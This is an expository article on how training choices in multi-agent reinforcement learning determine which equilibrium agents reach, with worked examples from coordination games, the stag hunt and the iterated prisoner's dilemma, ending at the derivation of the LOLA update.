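# Equilibrium selection in multi-agent training: how the training method decides which stable outcome agents learn

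## Why one game can have many stable outcomes

Equilibrium selection is the question of which stable outcome a group of decision-makers reaches when a game has several. It comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the classic treatment in 1988. It also arises in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. One training run can produce agents that cooperate while another run on the same game produces agents that do not, and both results can be stable. The result depends partly on the training method, so whoever sets up the training has some influence over it.

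### Basic terms

A game consists of a set of players, the actions each can take, and a rule that gives every player a numerical payoff for each combination of actions. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each keep left or right, and each gets a payoff of 1 for passing safely or 0 for crashing. In longer games, such as card games, the players act many times and see only part of the situation, and each player's payoff is the total over the whole game.

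A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. For example, a driver's policy could be "keep left", "keep left with probability 0.7", or "do what the other driver did last time".

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If two drivers approaching each other both keep left, a driver who alone moves to the right crashes, so "both keep left" is a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the definition in terms of training. At a Nash equilibrium, one more step of policy improvement for any single agent changes nothing. A stable outcome can still be worse for every player than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate earn 3 each, but either could earn 5 by defecting alone, and the only equilibrium is mutual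 defection, which pays 1 each. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but his theorem sets no upper limit on the number of equilibria.

A learning rule is the procedure an agent uses to change its policy based on experience, such as "after a crash, take that side less often". In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). In population training, an agent plays with a pool of different agents. For example, the StarCraft II program AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents with different styles and skill levels.

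Two training runs of the driving game that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, may end with one pair of drivers on the left and the other on the right. A basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which a learning rule ends at a given equilibrium. For example, if both drivers start by keeping left 60% of the time and each shifts towards the side that works better, they end up on the left, so their starting point is in the basin of "both keep left".

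### Three kinds of multiplicity

In the tables below, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell. The driving game has two equally good equilibria:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side of the road is better, and the drivers only need to match. Each solution is a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and works only because everyone follows it. Agents from separate training runs may learn different conventions and fail to coordinate when they meet, a problem that no score recorded within a single run would reveal. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use this table to describe a row player who learned one action in self-play and a column player who learned the other. They earn nothing together, despite perfect scores in training.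 Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving. Each run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

Other games have equilibria that are better or worse for everyone:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

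(A, A) is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning it pays every player more than any other equilibrium does. But (B, B) is also stable, because a player who switches to A alone drops from 1 to 0. Agents can get trapped there because both would have to switch together, and agents that each improve only their own policy don't coordinate such a switch. The trap is small in this game, since A is the better action whenever the partner plays it more than a quarter of the time. It can be much larger in the stag hunt, where the better equilibrium is also the riskier one.

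The third table is the battle of the sexes, the traditional name for a game about two people who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events:

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Here the equilibria favour different players. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises, choosing their favourite event two thirds of the time. They then miss each other with probability 5/9 and earn only 2/3 each, less than either would get by agreeing to the other's favourite. The game of chicken has a similar conflict, but the players need to choose different actions. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both yield they get 6 each, and if neither does they get 0. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one driver yields and the other drives on. The total payoff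 is highest when both yield, at 12 rather than 9, but that outcome is unstable because either driver could gain by driving on.

In the battle of the sexes, each agent's owner has a reason to steer the learning towards a different outcome. The owner is the person or firm that configures or trains the agent and receives its payoff. This conflict doesn't arise in the driving game, where any fixed agreement would do, or in the game with payoffs 3 and 1, where everyone would want the same outcome.

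### Why two-player zero-sum games escape the problem

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess, Go or two-player poker. Such a game can have many equilibria too, but it does not matter which one the players reach. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) contains a short proof. Write u(x, y) for the row player's payoff when the row player uses policy x and the column player uses policy y. The column player receives −u(x, y) and so wants u to be small. Suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. Then

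u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂).

The left inequality holds because the row player cannot gain by switching from x₁ to x₂ while the column player uses y₁. The right one holds because the column player cannot gain by switching from y₂ to y₁ while the row player uses x₂. Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁), so all these payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, v.

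The policies are also interchangeable. If the row player uses x₂ from one equilibrium and the column player uses y₁ from the other, the pair is also an equilibrium, because the row player can get no more than v against y₁ and the column player cannot push the row player below v against x₂. Two perfect chess programs from separate training runs might favour different openings, but a game between them would end with the same result as either program playing itself.

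An equilibrium policy in such a game also guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one it never met in training. Self-play therefore suits these games well, but it can still fail to reach an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran a standard learning rule in self-play on rock-paper-scissors, starting the two policies close to the equilibrium. They drifted away from it, and after two thousand steps one player's probability of choosing rock had fallen from 0.4 to 0.138. In theory the average of the policies over time still converges to equilibrium, so a trainer can use the average instead of the final policy.

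The guarantee holds only when there are two players and their payoffs are opposed. In the battle of the sexes, where payoffs are not opposed, both players get 0 if the row player uses its policy from (Opera, Opera) and the column player uses its policy from (Football, Football). Adding players breaks the guarantee even when payoffs still sum to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points to a simple construction that adds a dummy third player, who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. This turns the battle of the sexes into a three-player zero-sum game whose equilibria still favour different players.

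An equilibrium policy may also fail to protect its player when several opponents change their strategies at once. MacQueen and Wright construct a game in which player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack one another. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other. If only one of them switched to attacking player 0, that attacker would gain exactly as much from the switch as they lost by leaving themselves exposed. But if both switch, player 0 suffers two undefended attacks. A Nash equilibrium allows this because it only rules out profitable deviations by one player at a time.

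Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee, and programs based on it have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright's proposed explanation is that some multiplayer games are close to a collection of two-player games with opposed payoffs. If the equilibria of the whole game are also nearly equilibria of each pairwise game, self-play produces policies that hold up against new opponents. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a simplified version, suggest that self-play ends up in a region where this is roughly true. Self-play's success in poker thus depends on a property that a coordination game such as driving lacks.

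### Why a convergence proof does not settle the outcome

Much of the theory of multi-agent learning consists of proofs that a learning rule converges. Zhang, Shamma and Li (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most of this work shows only that the agents reach some equilibrium, although the equilibria of a single game can differ drastically in performance. At an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the battle of the sexes, this is true at (Opera, Opera), at (Football, Football) and at the randomised equilibrium between them, so a proof that learning converges to an equilibrium does not show which of the three the agents will reach. Garrido-Merchán concludes that convergence to a Nash equilibrium "is not a performance claim", since the same player can receive a payoff of 2 at one equilibrium of this game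 and 0.67 at another.

Some theorems identify which equilibrium a run will reach, but only for runs that begin near it. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) starts from such a result for policy gradient, a learning rule that adjusts each agent's policy in the direction that raises that agent's payoff. Under this result, a run converges to an equilibrium if it begins close enough and the equilibrium meets certain stability conditions. Both good and bad equilibria can meet those conditions, so the paper studies the probability that a run enters the neighbourhood of a chosen equilibrium within a fixed number of steps.

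Zhang and colleagues collect proven results on learning rules in which agents occasionally make mistakes. As the mistakes become rare, the group spends nearly all its time at particular outcomes. Under certain conditions, a rule that Pradelski and Young published in 2012 favours the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. A rule that Marden and colleagues published in the same year favours the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if it is not an equilibrium. In the same game of chicken, the first rule would lead to one driver yielding and the second to both yielding.

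Such results are still hard to extend. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) states that there is limited understanding of how an algorithm's design influences which equilibrium is selected. Garrido-Merchán lists predicting which convention a given rule will produce as an open problem, because the known method for finding the outcomes that survive rare mistakes requires a calculation that grows exponentially, and no one has an approximation that could make the prediction from samples.

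### What the person running the training chooses

At least six choices could tip a run towards one equilibrium or another:

- The starting policy decides which basin the run begins in. An agent that first imitates human play starts from a different place than one that begins by acting at random.
- The learning rule determines where the basins lie. In a stag hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues found that policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of starting points. A rule that also took into account how each agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns reached it from 42.6%.
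- Exploration is how often an agent tries actions other than the one that currently looks best. It exposes partners to unexpected behaviour, and some equilibria withstand that better than others. If a trainer rewards randomness strongly enough, a game with several equilibria can be left with a single resting point.
- Changes to the reward can speed up learning in the same game or replace it with a different game. Paying each driver a bonus of 2 for keeping right, whatever the other does, makes right the better choice in every case and removes the left-hand equilibrium altogether.
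- Training partners determine which behaviour an agent has to fit. Copies of itself share its conventions, while a varied pool may not.
- Memory determines what a policy can respond to. An agent that remembers the last round can play tit-for-tat, repeating its partner's previous move, and so punish defection. In a repeated game this can sustain cooperation that a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cannot.

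Chance also affects which equilibrium agents learn. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines Nash-Q, an algorithm that estimates payoffs and then computes an equilibrium from the estimates. When several equilibria exist, small errors in the estimates can change which one it picks. The paper's analysis therefore fixes a selection rule in advance and breaks ties in favor of the equilibrium whose worst-off player does best. Most training methods have no such rule, so separating the effect of a training choice from that of the random seed takes many runs with different seeds for each setting. Trainers can also use this variation to influence the outcome by running the training many times and deploying only the agents that settled on the preferred equilibrium.

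## The stag hunt: how starting points and noise decide

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a group of hunters is tracking a stag when a hare runs past. Suppose that a hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, while one who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise.

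| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players hunt stag, they are at a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 3. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since switching to stag alone would drop a hunter from 3 to 0. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but many learning methods lead them to hare.

If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has an average payoff of 4q and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only if q is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the payoffs are equal, which gives a third equilibrium where both players randomise, hunting stag with probability 3/4. This equilibrium is unstable because a small shift in either direction makes one action better, and learning then moves the players further away.

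### Starting points

In a large population whose members meet at random and gradually shift towards the action that currently earns more, stag earns more only if more than three quarters of them hunt it. Everyone therefore ends up hunting stag if the starting share is above three quarters, and hare if it is below. If the starting share is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the population ends up hunting stag a quarter of the time. The same holds for a single policy that learns in self-play, since its partner is always a copy of itself.

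Suppose two agents with separate policies each start with a random probability of hunting stag. Both start above 3/4 in only 1/16 of cases, and they learn to hunt stag. Both start below 3/4 in 9/16 of cases, and they learn to hunt hare. In the remaining 6/16, one starts above and the other below, so the result depends on the learning rule. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on the chance that policy gradient finds the stag equilibrium from random starting points. With these payoffs, the limit is 7/16, the share of cases in which at least one agent starts above 3/4.

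The true figure can be much lower than this limit. In a simple form of policy gradient, each agent's probability of hunting stag changes at a rate equal to stag's current advantage. If the agents' probabilities are p and q, then p changes at the rate 4q − 3 and q at the rate 4p − 3. Their sum changes at the rate 4(p + q) − 6, so it grows if it starts above 3/2 and shrinks if it starts below. Only 1/8 of all starting pairs have a sum above 3/2.

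Neural-network agents usually start from a worse point than a randomly chosen one. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) point out in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies choose almost uniformly among actions early in training, and that trainers often add a reward for randomness that keeps them doing so. Against a partner who picks at random, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare has 3. Each agent therefore shifts towards hare, which makes stag even less attractive to the other.

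Experiments show the same tendency. Tang and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used form of policy gradient, on stag hunts where an agent that hunted stag alone lost between 5 and 100 points. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection distinguishes two ways one equilibrium can be better than another. Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives both players a higher payoff. Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric two-action game means that it earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2.

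The general definition of risk dominance for two-player, two-action games also covers games where the players have different payoffs. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A player who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, so its product is 1 × 1 = 1. A player who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3 − 0 = 3, so its product is 3 × 3 = 9, which makes hare risk-dominant.

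Risk dominance depends on payoffs that the players never receive at either equilibrium. If a lone stag hunter got 2.5 instead of 0, the payoffs at both equilibria would stay the same. But a player leaving the hare equilibrium would lose only 0.5, the threshold for hunting stag would fall from 3/4 to 1/3, and stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) notes that in a symmetric game of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction. In games with more actions, actions that no equilibrium uses can also change the sizes of the basins.

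### Reinforcement learners that settle for less

An early study of this problem in machine learning looked at games where the agents always receive identical payoffs. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their penalty game, each cell shows the payoff that both agents receive, and k is zero or negative:

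| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a2 | k | 0 | 10 |

Both agents receive 10 at the equilibria (a0, b0) and (a2, b2), and 2 at (a1, b1). If k is −100 and the partner is still choosing at random, a0 and a2 each average −30, while a1 averages 2/3. Both agents therefore learn to avoid the actions that could have given them 10, and they almost always settle on (a1, b1). The closer k is to zero, the more often they find one of the better equilibria.

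In the same paper's climbing game, agents can improve step by step and still stop short of the best outcome. They typically first settle on a pair of actions that pays 5, although it is not an equilibrium. One agent then finds a change that raises the payoff to 6, and the other responds with one that raises it to 7. Another pair pays 11, but both agents must switch at once to reach it, and if only one switches, they get −30.

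Claus and Boutilier also tested whether more information would help by comparing agents that ignored their partner with agents that observed the partner's actions and learned the value of every combination of actions. The better-informed agents did little better. They could know that a combination worth 10 existed and still avoid it, because they chose the best response to what they expected their partner to do. Under the paper's conditions, which include exploration that fades over time, both types converge to an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one.

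### Rare mistakes and the long run

In the cases so far, the starting point largely decides the outcome. If agents keep making occasional mistakes, however, they can eventually leave any equilibrium, and the outcome depends on how hard each one is to leave. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published the main results on this in 1993.

Suppose each of 100 hunters chooses the best response to what the others did last round, but occasionally picks the wrong action. Moving the population from all hare to all stag takes about 75 mistakes in the same round, while the reverse takes only about 25. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the chance of leaving hare is on the order of ε⁷⁵ and that of leaving stag is on the order of ε²⁵. As ε approaches zero, the population spends nearly all its time at hare, wherever it started.

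Young's model doesn't need a large population. As Wang and Sandholm describe it in *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time*, each agent remembers recent rounds, draws a random sample from them and plays the best response to its partner's actions in that sample. Suppose two hunters remember 40 rounds and sample 10, and a hunter chooses stag only if the sample contains at least 8 stags. Leaving the hare equilibrium then requires one hunter to choose stag by mistake at least 8 times within the other's memory, while 3 mistaken hare choices are enough to leave the stag equilibrium.

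An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time agents spend there does not approach zero as the mistake rate does. With only two equilibria, the stochastically stable one is the one that takes more mistakes to leave. With more than two, each equilibrium is scored by the set of routes leading to it from all the others that requires the fewest mistakes in total, and the equilibrium with the smallest total is stochastically stable. Here, moving from stag to hare takes 3 mistakes and moving from hare to stag takes 8, so hare is stochastically stable.

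A population can take so long to reach its long-run outcome that the outcome doesn't matter. If the 100 hunters each make a mistake 1% of the time, the chance that at least 25 do so in the same round is about 1 in 10²⁷, so a population that starts at stag would in practice stay there. With two hunters and a memory of 40 rounds, the chance that a given hunter makes at least 3 mistakes within that memory is about 0.75%, so the stag equilibrium could collapse within an ordinary training run. Noise is therefore most likely to override the starting point in small groups with short memories, and least likely to in large groups that make few mistakes.

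### Changing the kind of mistake

The result also depends on which mistakes agents make. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its action, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to ε^(−u), where u is the action's payoff. A hunter at the stag equilibrium loses 1 by switching to hare and does so with probability close to ε, while a hunter at the hare equilibrium loses 3 by switching to stag and does so with probability close to ε³. In the long run, the pair is at the hare equilibrium 1/ε² times as often as at the stag equilibrium, or 100 times as often if ε is 0.1.

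Log-linear learning favours the outcome with the highest potential, which is not always the worse outcome. The potential is a single function that changes by exactly the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. In the stag hunt above, it is 3 at the hare equilibrium, 1 at the stag equilibrium and 0 elsewhere. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that in symmetric two-action coordination games the potential is always highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium. But when all agents receive the same payoff, that payoff is itself a potential, so log-linear learning favours the best joint outcome.

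The 2012 rule of Marden and colleagues can favour stag because agents are more likely to settle on an action when they earn more. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its last action, while a discontent agent chooses at random. After any change in the agents' actions, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. If 4 points correspond to r = 1, hunters who catch a stag together are certain to become content, while a hunter who catches a hare becomes content with probability only ε^(1/4). As ε shrinks, agents become less likely to settle on hare.

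Zhang and colleagues extend such rules from one-round games to games with several stages. A critic estimates the total future payoff of every combination of actions in each situation, and an actor applies the chosen one-round rule, treating those estimates as payoffs. They prove that the selection result also holds in games with several stages, so a trainer can change the outcome by changing the rule.

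In a two-stage stag hunt, two hunters must pursue the stag through both stages to receive 3.75 each, while a hare is worth 2 to a lone hunter or 1 each if they share it. Over 100 runs, log-linear learning led the agents to choose hare nearly all the time, while the rule of Marden and colleagues brought them closer to choosing stag. In another game, both agents received the same reward for digging together at one of two sites. One site gave 1 at first and 0.5 later, and the other gave nothing at first and 2 later. In this game, log-linear learning led the agents to the better site.

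The guarantee for log-linear learning requires the game to have a potential. The guarantee for the rule of Marden and colleagues requires that any subset of the agents can always affect the payoff of someone outside it. The stag hunt in which hare always yields 3 fails this second condition, because a hunter cannot change the payoff of a partner who hunts hare. Making hare yield slightly less when both hunt it would fix this. In the multi-stage version, the condition must hold in every situation and at every stage. The theorems also describe only the limit of endless learning with vanishing mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how long the agents would take to reach that limit.

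### Raising and then lowering exploration

Trainers often vary exploration on purpose during a run. Leonardos and Piliouras study the effect of this in a smooth version of Q-learning, where an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/δ). When the exploration rate δ is close to zero, the agent nearly always picks the better action, and when δ is very large, it picks almost uniformly.

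Suppose both hunters have learned to hunt stag, and one begins to explore more while the other does not explore at all. Stag's advantage for the exploring hunter is 4 − 3 = 1, so it hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/δ)). Once δ rises above about 0.91, this probability falls below 3/4 and the partner does better by hunting hare. After the partner switches, stag becomes the worse action for the exploring hunter too, and both keep hunting hare even when exploration returns to zero. If both explore at the same rate, the stag equilibrium disappears at a lower δ of about 0.28.

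Once both hunters hunt hare, exploration cannot bring them back to stag. Against a partner who hunts hare, the exploring hunter chooses stag less than half the time however large δ is, which is never often enough to make switching to stag worthwhile for the partner. Even a hunter who chose completely at random would hunt stag with probability 1/2, which is still inside the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium, where both hunt hare. Two runs that both end with no exploration can therefore reach different equilibria if one of them explored heavily along the way, so the final exploration rate does not determine the outcome by itself.

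The same process can help in other games. Leonardos and Piliouras show that when the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, a period of high exploration moves agents to it from the worse equilibrium. They prove that the gain or loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. In the battle of the sexes, the result depends on when and how strongly each agent explores. Their continuous model assumes that agents respond to exact average payoffs, so it leaves out the sampling noise of a real training run.

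### Rewarding agents for their partner's payoff

A trainer can also move the threshold itself. Suppose each hunter's training reward is the average of both hunters' payoffs. A lone stag hunter and a partner who catches a hare now receive 1.5 each:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Hare | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

Against a partner who hunts stag with probability q, stag yields 4q + 1.5(1 − q) and hare yields 1.5q + 3(1 − q). The expected payoffs are equal when 4q = 1.5, so the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8. Since this is below 1/2, stag is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. In a single population, the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from 1/4 to 5/8.

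Peysakhovich and Lerer call such agents prosocial. They define an agent's reward as (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's, so an agent with α = 0 is selfish, and α = 1/2 makes the reward the average of the two payoffs. In the stag hunt above, the threshold is 3(1 − α)/4. Their main theorem is that the basin of the stag equilibrium grows as either player becomes more prosocial.

Making only one agent prosocial can therefore help. Under the simple policy gradient used earlier, 12.5% of starting pairs lead to stag if both agents are selfish, about 38% if one is prosocial, and about 72% if both are. In experiments with a similar stag hunt, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. So even an owner who cares only about its own agent's payoff may have a reason to train it on a prosocial reward, since the agent earns 4 instead of 3 if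 the pair ends up at stag.

The strategy depends on the partner adapting. If the partner keeps hunting stag with probability 1/2, a prosocial agent hunts stag because 1/2 is above its threshold of 3/8. It earns 2 on average, while a selfish agent would hunt hare and earn 3. In a social dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other's cooperation, the partner may exploit a prosocial agent indefinitely.

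A single prosocial agent also has less influence in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a star-shaped network, where four interacted only with the one in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted stag. When all five interacted with one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested a game in which each player chooses how much effort to contribute to a project, and the lowest contribution determines its success. Even when all five players were prosocial, they coordinated poorly.

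The same paper's grid-world experiments show that exploration can limit the benefit of having one prosocial agent. In one game, the agents earned more by letting plants ripen before picking them, and a single prosocial agent helped because random movement often led the agents to ripe plants. In another, a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt any agent that met it alone. Agents moving at random usually met the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it.

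### Randomising the rewards

Tang and colleagues change the rewards only to find the equilibrium. Their method, reward randomisation, creates many versions of a game with different payoffs and trains a pair of agents on each. It then tests every pair in the original game and keeps the best. It can also train that pair further on the original rewards, since policies learned in another version may not be an equilibrium in the original game.

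Training on changed payoffs works because hunting stag is the same behaviour whatever the payoffs are. It is easy to learn in a version of the game where a lone stag hunter loses little, and once both agents have learned it, neither gains by abandoning it under the original payoffs. Tang and colleagues prove that if all four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 for each run, N training runs find the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. Ten runs are enough for a probability above 99%.

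Repeating ordinary training can also work, since at the 1/8 success rate calculated earlier, 35 runs give a 99% chance of reaching stag at least once. But the advantage of randomised rewards grows as hunting stag alone becomes riskier. If a lone stag hunter lost 100 points instead of getting 0, ordinary policy gradient would succeed in at most about 2% of runs and need more than 230 runs for the same 99% chance, while the bound for randomised rewards would not change.

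In more complex games, the trainer needs a manageable set of rewards to vary. Tang and colleagues keep the events that earn points fixed and change only how much each is worth. This method found cooperative strategies in two grid-world games and in Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by absorbing smaller ones, while standard policy gradient kept converging to worse equilibria. The trainer must be able to train both agents together, run the training many times and decide how to score the results. Deciding how to score them is easy in the stag hunt but not when the players prefer different equilibria.

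### Assuming that the partner will cooperate

Agents can also learn to hunt stag if they choose actions by the best result each could bring. Claus and Boutilier tried this in the penalty game with k = −10. Agents that acted as if their partner would make the matching choice did badly, because two equilibria gave a reward of 10 and the agents could not coordinate on one. When the agents also took into account how likely their partner was to match each action, they reached one of the best equilibria every time. The experiments were small and came without a general proof.

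Wang and Sandholm's *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* later gave the first algorithm that provably reaches a best equilibrium in any game where all agents have the same expected payoff, including multi-stage games. As the agents learn the payoffs, they construct a simplified game that assigns a payoff of 1 to every combination of actions that looks nearly optimal and 0 to all others, so inferior equilibria no longer attract them. They then use a modified version of Young's sampling rule to agree on one of the remaining combinations. The standard for "nearly optimal" tightens over time, but slowly enough that errors in the estimates do not eliminate the true optimum.

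In Pareto Actor-Critic, an optimistic policy gradient method from Christianos and colleagues, a critic learns the value of each combination of actions. Each agent then updates its policy assuming that the others will respond to each of its actions in the way that gives that agent the highest payoff. In the stag hunt above, an agent values stag at 4 and hare at 3 even if its partner currently always hunts hare. Both agents therefore move towards stag from any starting point where they still try both actions.

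The assumption makes sense only in no-conflict games, where the same outcomes are best for every agent. In the battle of the sexes, each agent would expect the other to give way. The method also needs centralised training, in which agents share information while they learn, although each can act alone afterwards. The number of action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the paper offers an approximate version for larger groups, which scored somewhat lower.

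Christianos and colleagues report that their method reached a best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-player, two-action no-conflict games and in three larger no-conflict games from Claus and Boutilier. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of the more complex tasks they tested. The agents trained together in all these tests, so they were right to be optimistic about one another. An agent that had learned to hunt stag this way would earn 0 if it later met a partner trained to hunt hare.

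## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: defection, cooperation or extortion

In the stag hunt, a player who expects the partner to cooperate wants to cooperate too. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the partner does, so cooperation can be stable only if the players meet repeatedly and respond to each other's earlier choices. The iterated prisoner's dilemma is this repeated game. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied it with these payoffs per round:

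| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If both players defect in a round, each receives −2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2.

### Why defection and cooperation are both stable

If the players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect what follows, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, cooperation becomes possible when the players do not know how long the game will last. Researchers usually model this as an endless game with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff in the current round, so a higher γ means more patient players.

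Permanent defection is an equilibrium for every γ. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating costs 1 and gains nothing.

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move, is also an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Against a tit-for-tat player, permanent cooperation gives −1 in every round, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − γ). Permanent defection gives 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one, for a total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is better if γ is above 1/2. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gives 0 and −3 over two rounds instead of −1 and −1, which is better only if γ is below 1/2. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, where permanent cooperation totals −25 and permanent defection totals −48.

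According to the folk theorem, a result about repeated games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria when the players are patient. Some of these equilibria favour one player over the other.

### Why independent learners usually defect

A naive learner adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff and treats its partner's policy as fixed. A simplified model shows why this tends to produce defection. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and with probability q after its partner defected. The partner, agent 2, cooperates in a share x of rounds, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then cooperates in a share px + q(1 − x) of rounds. Ignoring discounting, the average payoffs per round are

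V₁ = −2 + 2x − [px + q(1 − x)]

V₂ = −2 + 2[px + q(1 − x)] − x.

With x fixed, raising p or q only makes agent 1 cooperate more often, which lowers its payoff. A naive agent 1 therefore lowers both until it always defects. The partner's payoff changes by 2(p − q) − 1 for each unit increase in x, so the partner gains from cooperating only if p exceeds q by more than 1/2. Policies that start close to random don't respond strongly enough to the partner's actions to meet this condition, so the partner learns to defect as well.

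Foerster and colleagues found the same tendency when both agents remembered the previous round. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At the end of training, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round across 50 runs, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

### How LOLA leads to tit-for-tat

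Foerster and colleagues proposed an alternative called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). It was an early form of opponent shaping, in which an agent, as it learns, takes into account how its behaviour changes what the other agents learn.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the lists of numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected payoff. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase its payoff after the partner's next update, Δθ₂:

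V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

Here ∇₂V₁ lists how fast agent 1's payoff changes with each number in the partner's policy. The approximation holds for small updates. LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so that

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂.

Substituting this into the first formula and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update, where δ is agent 1's own step size:

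θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

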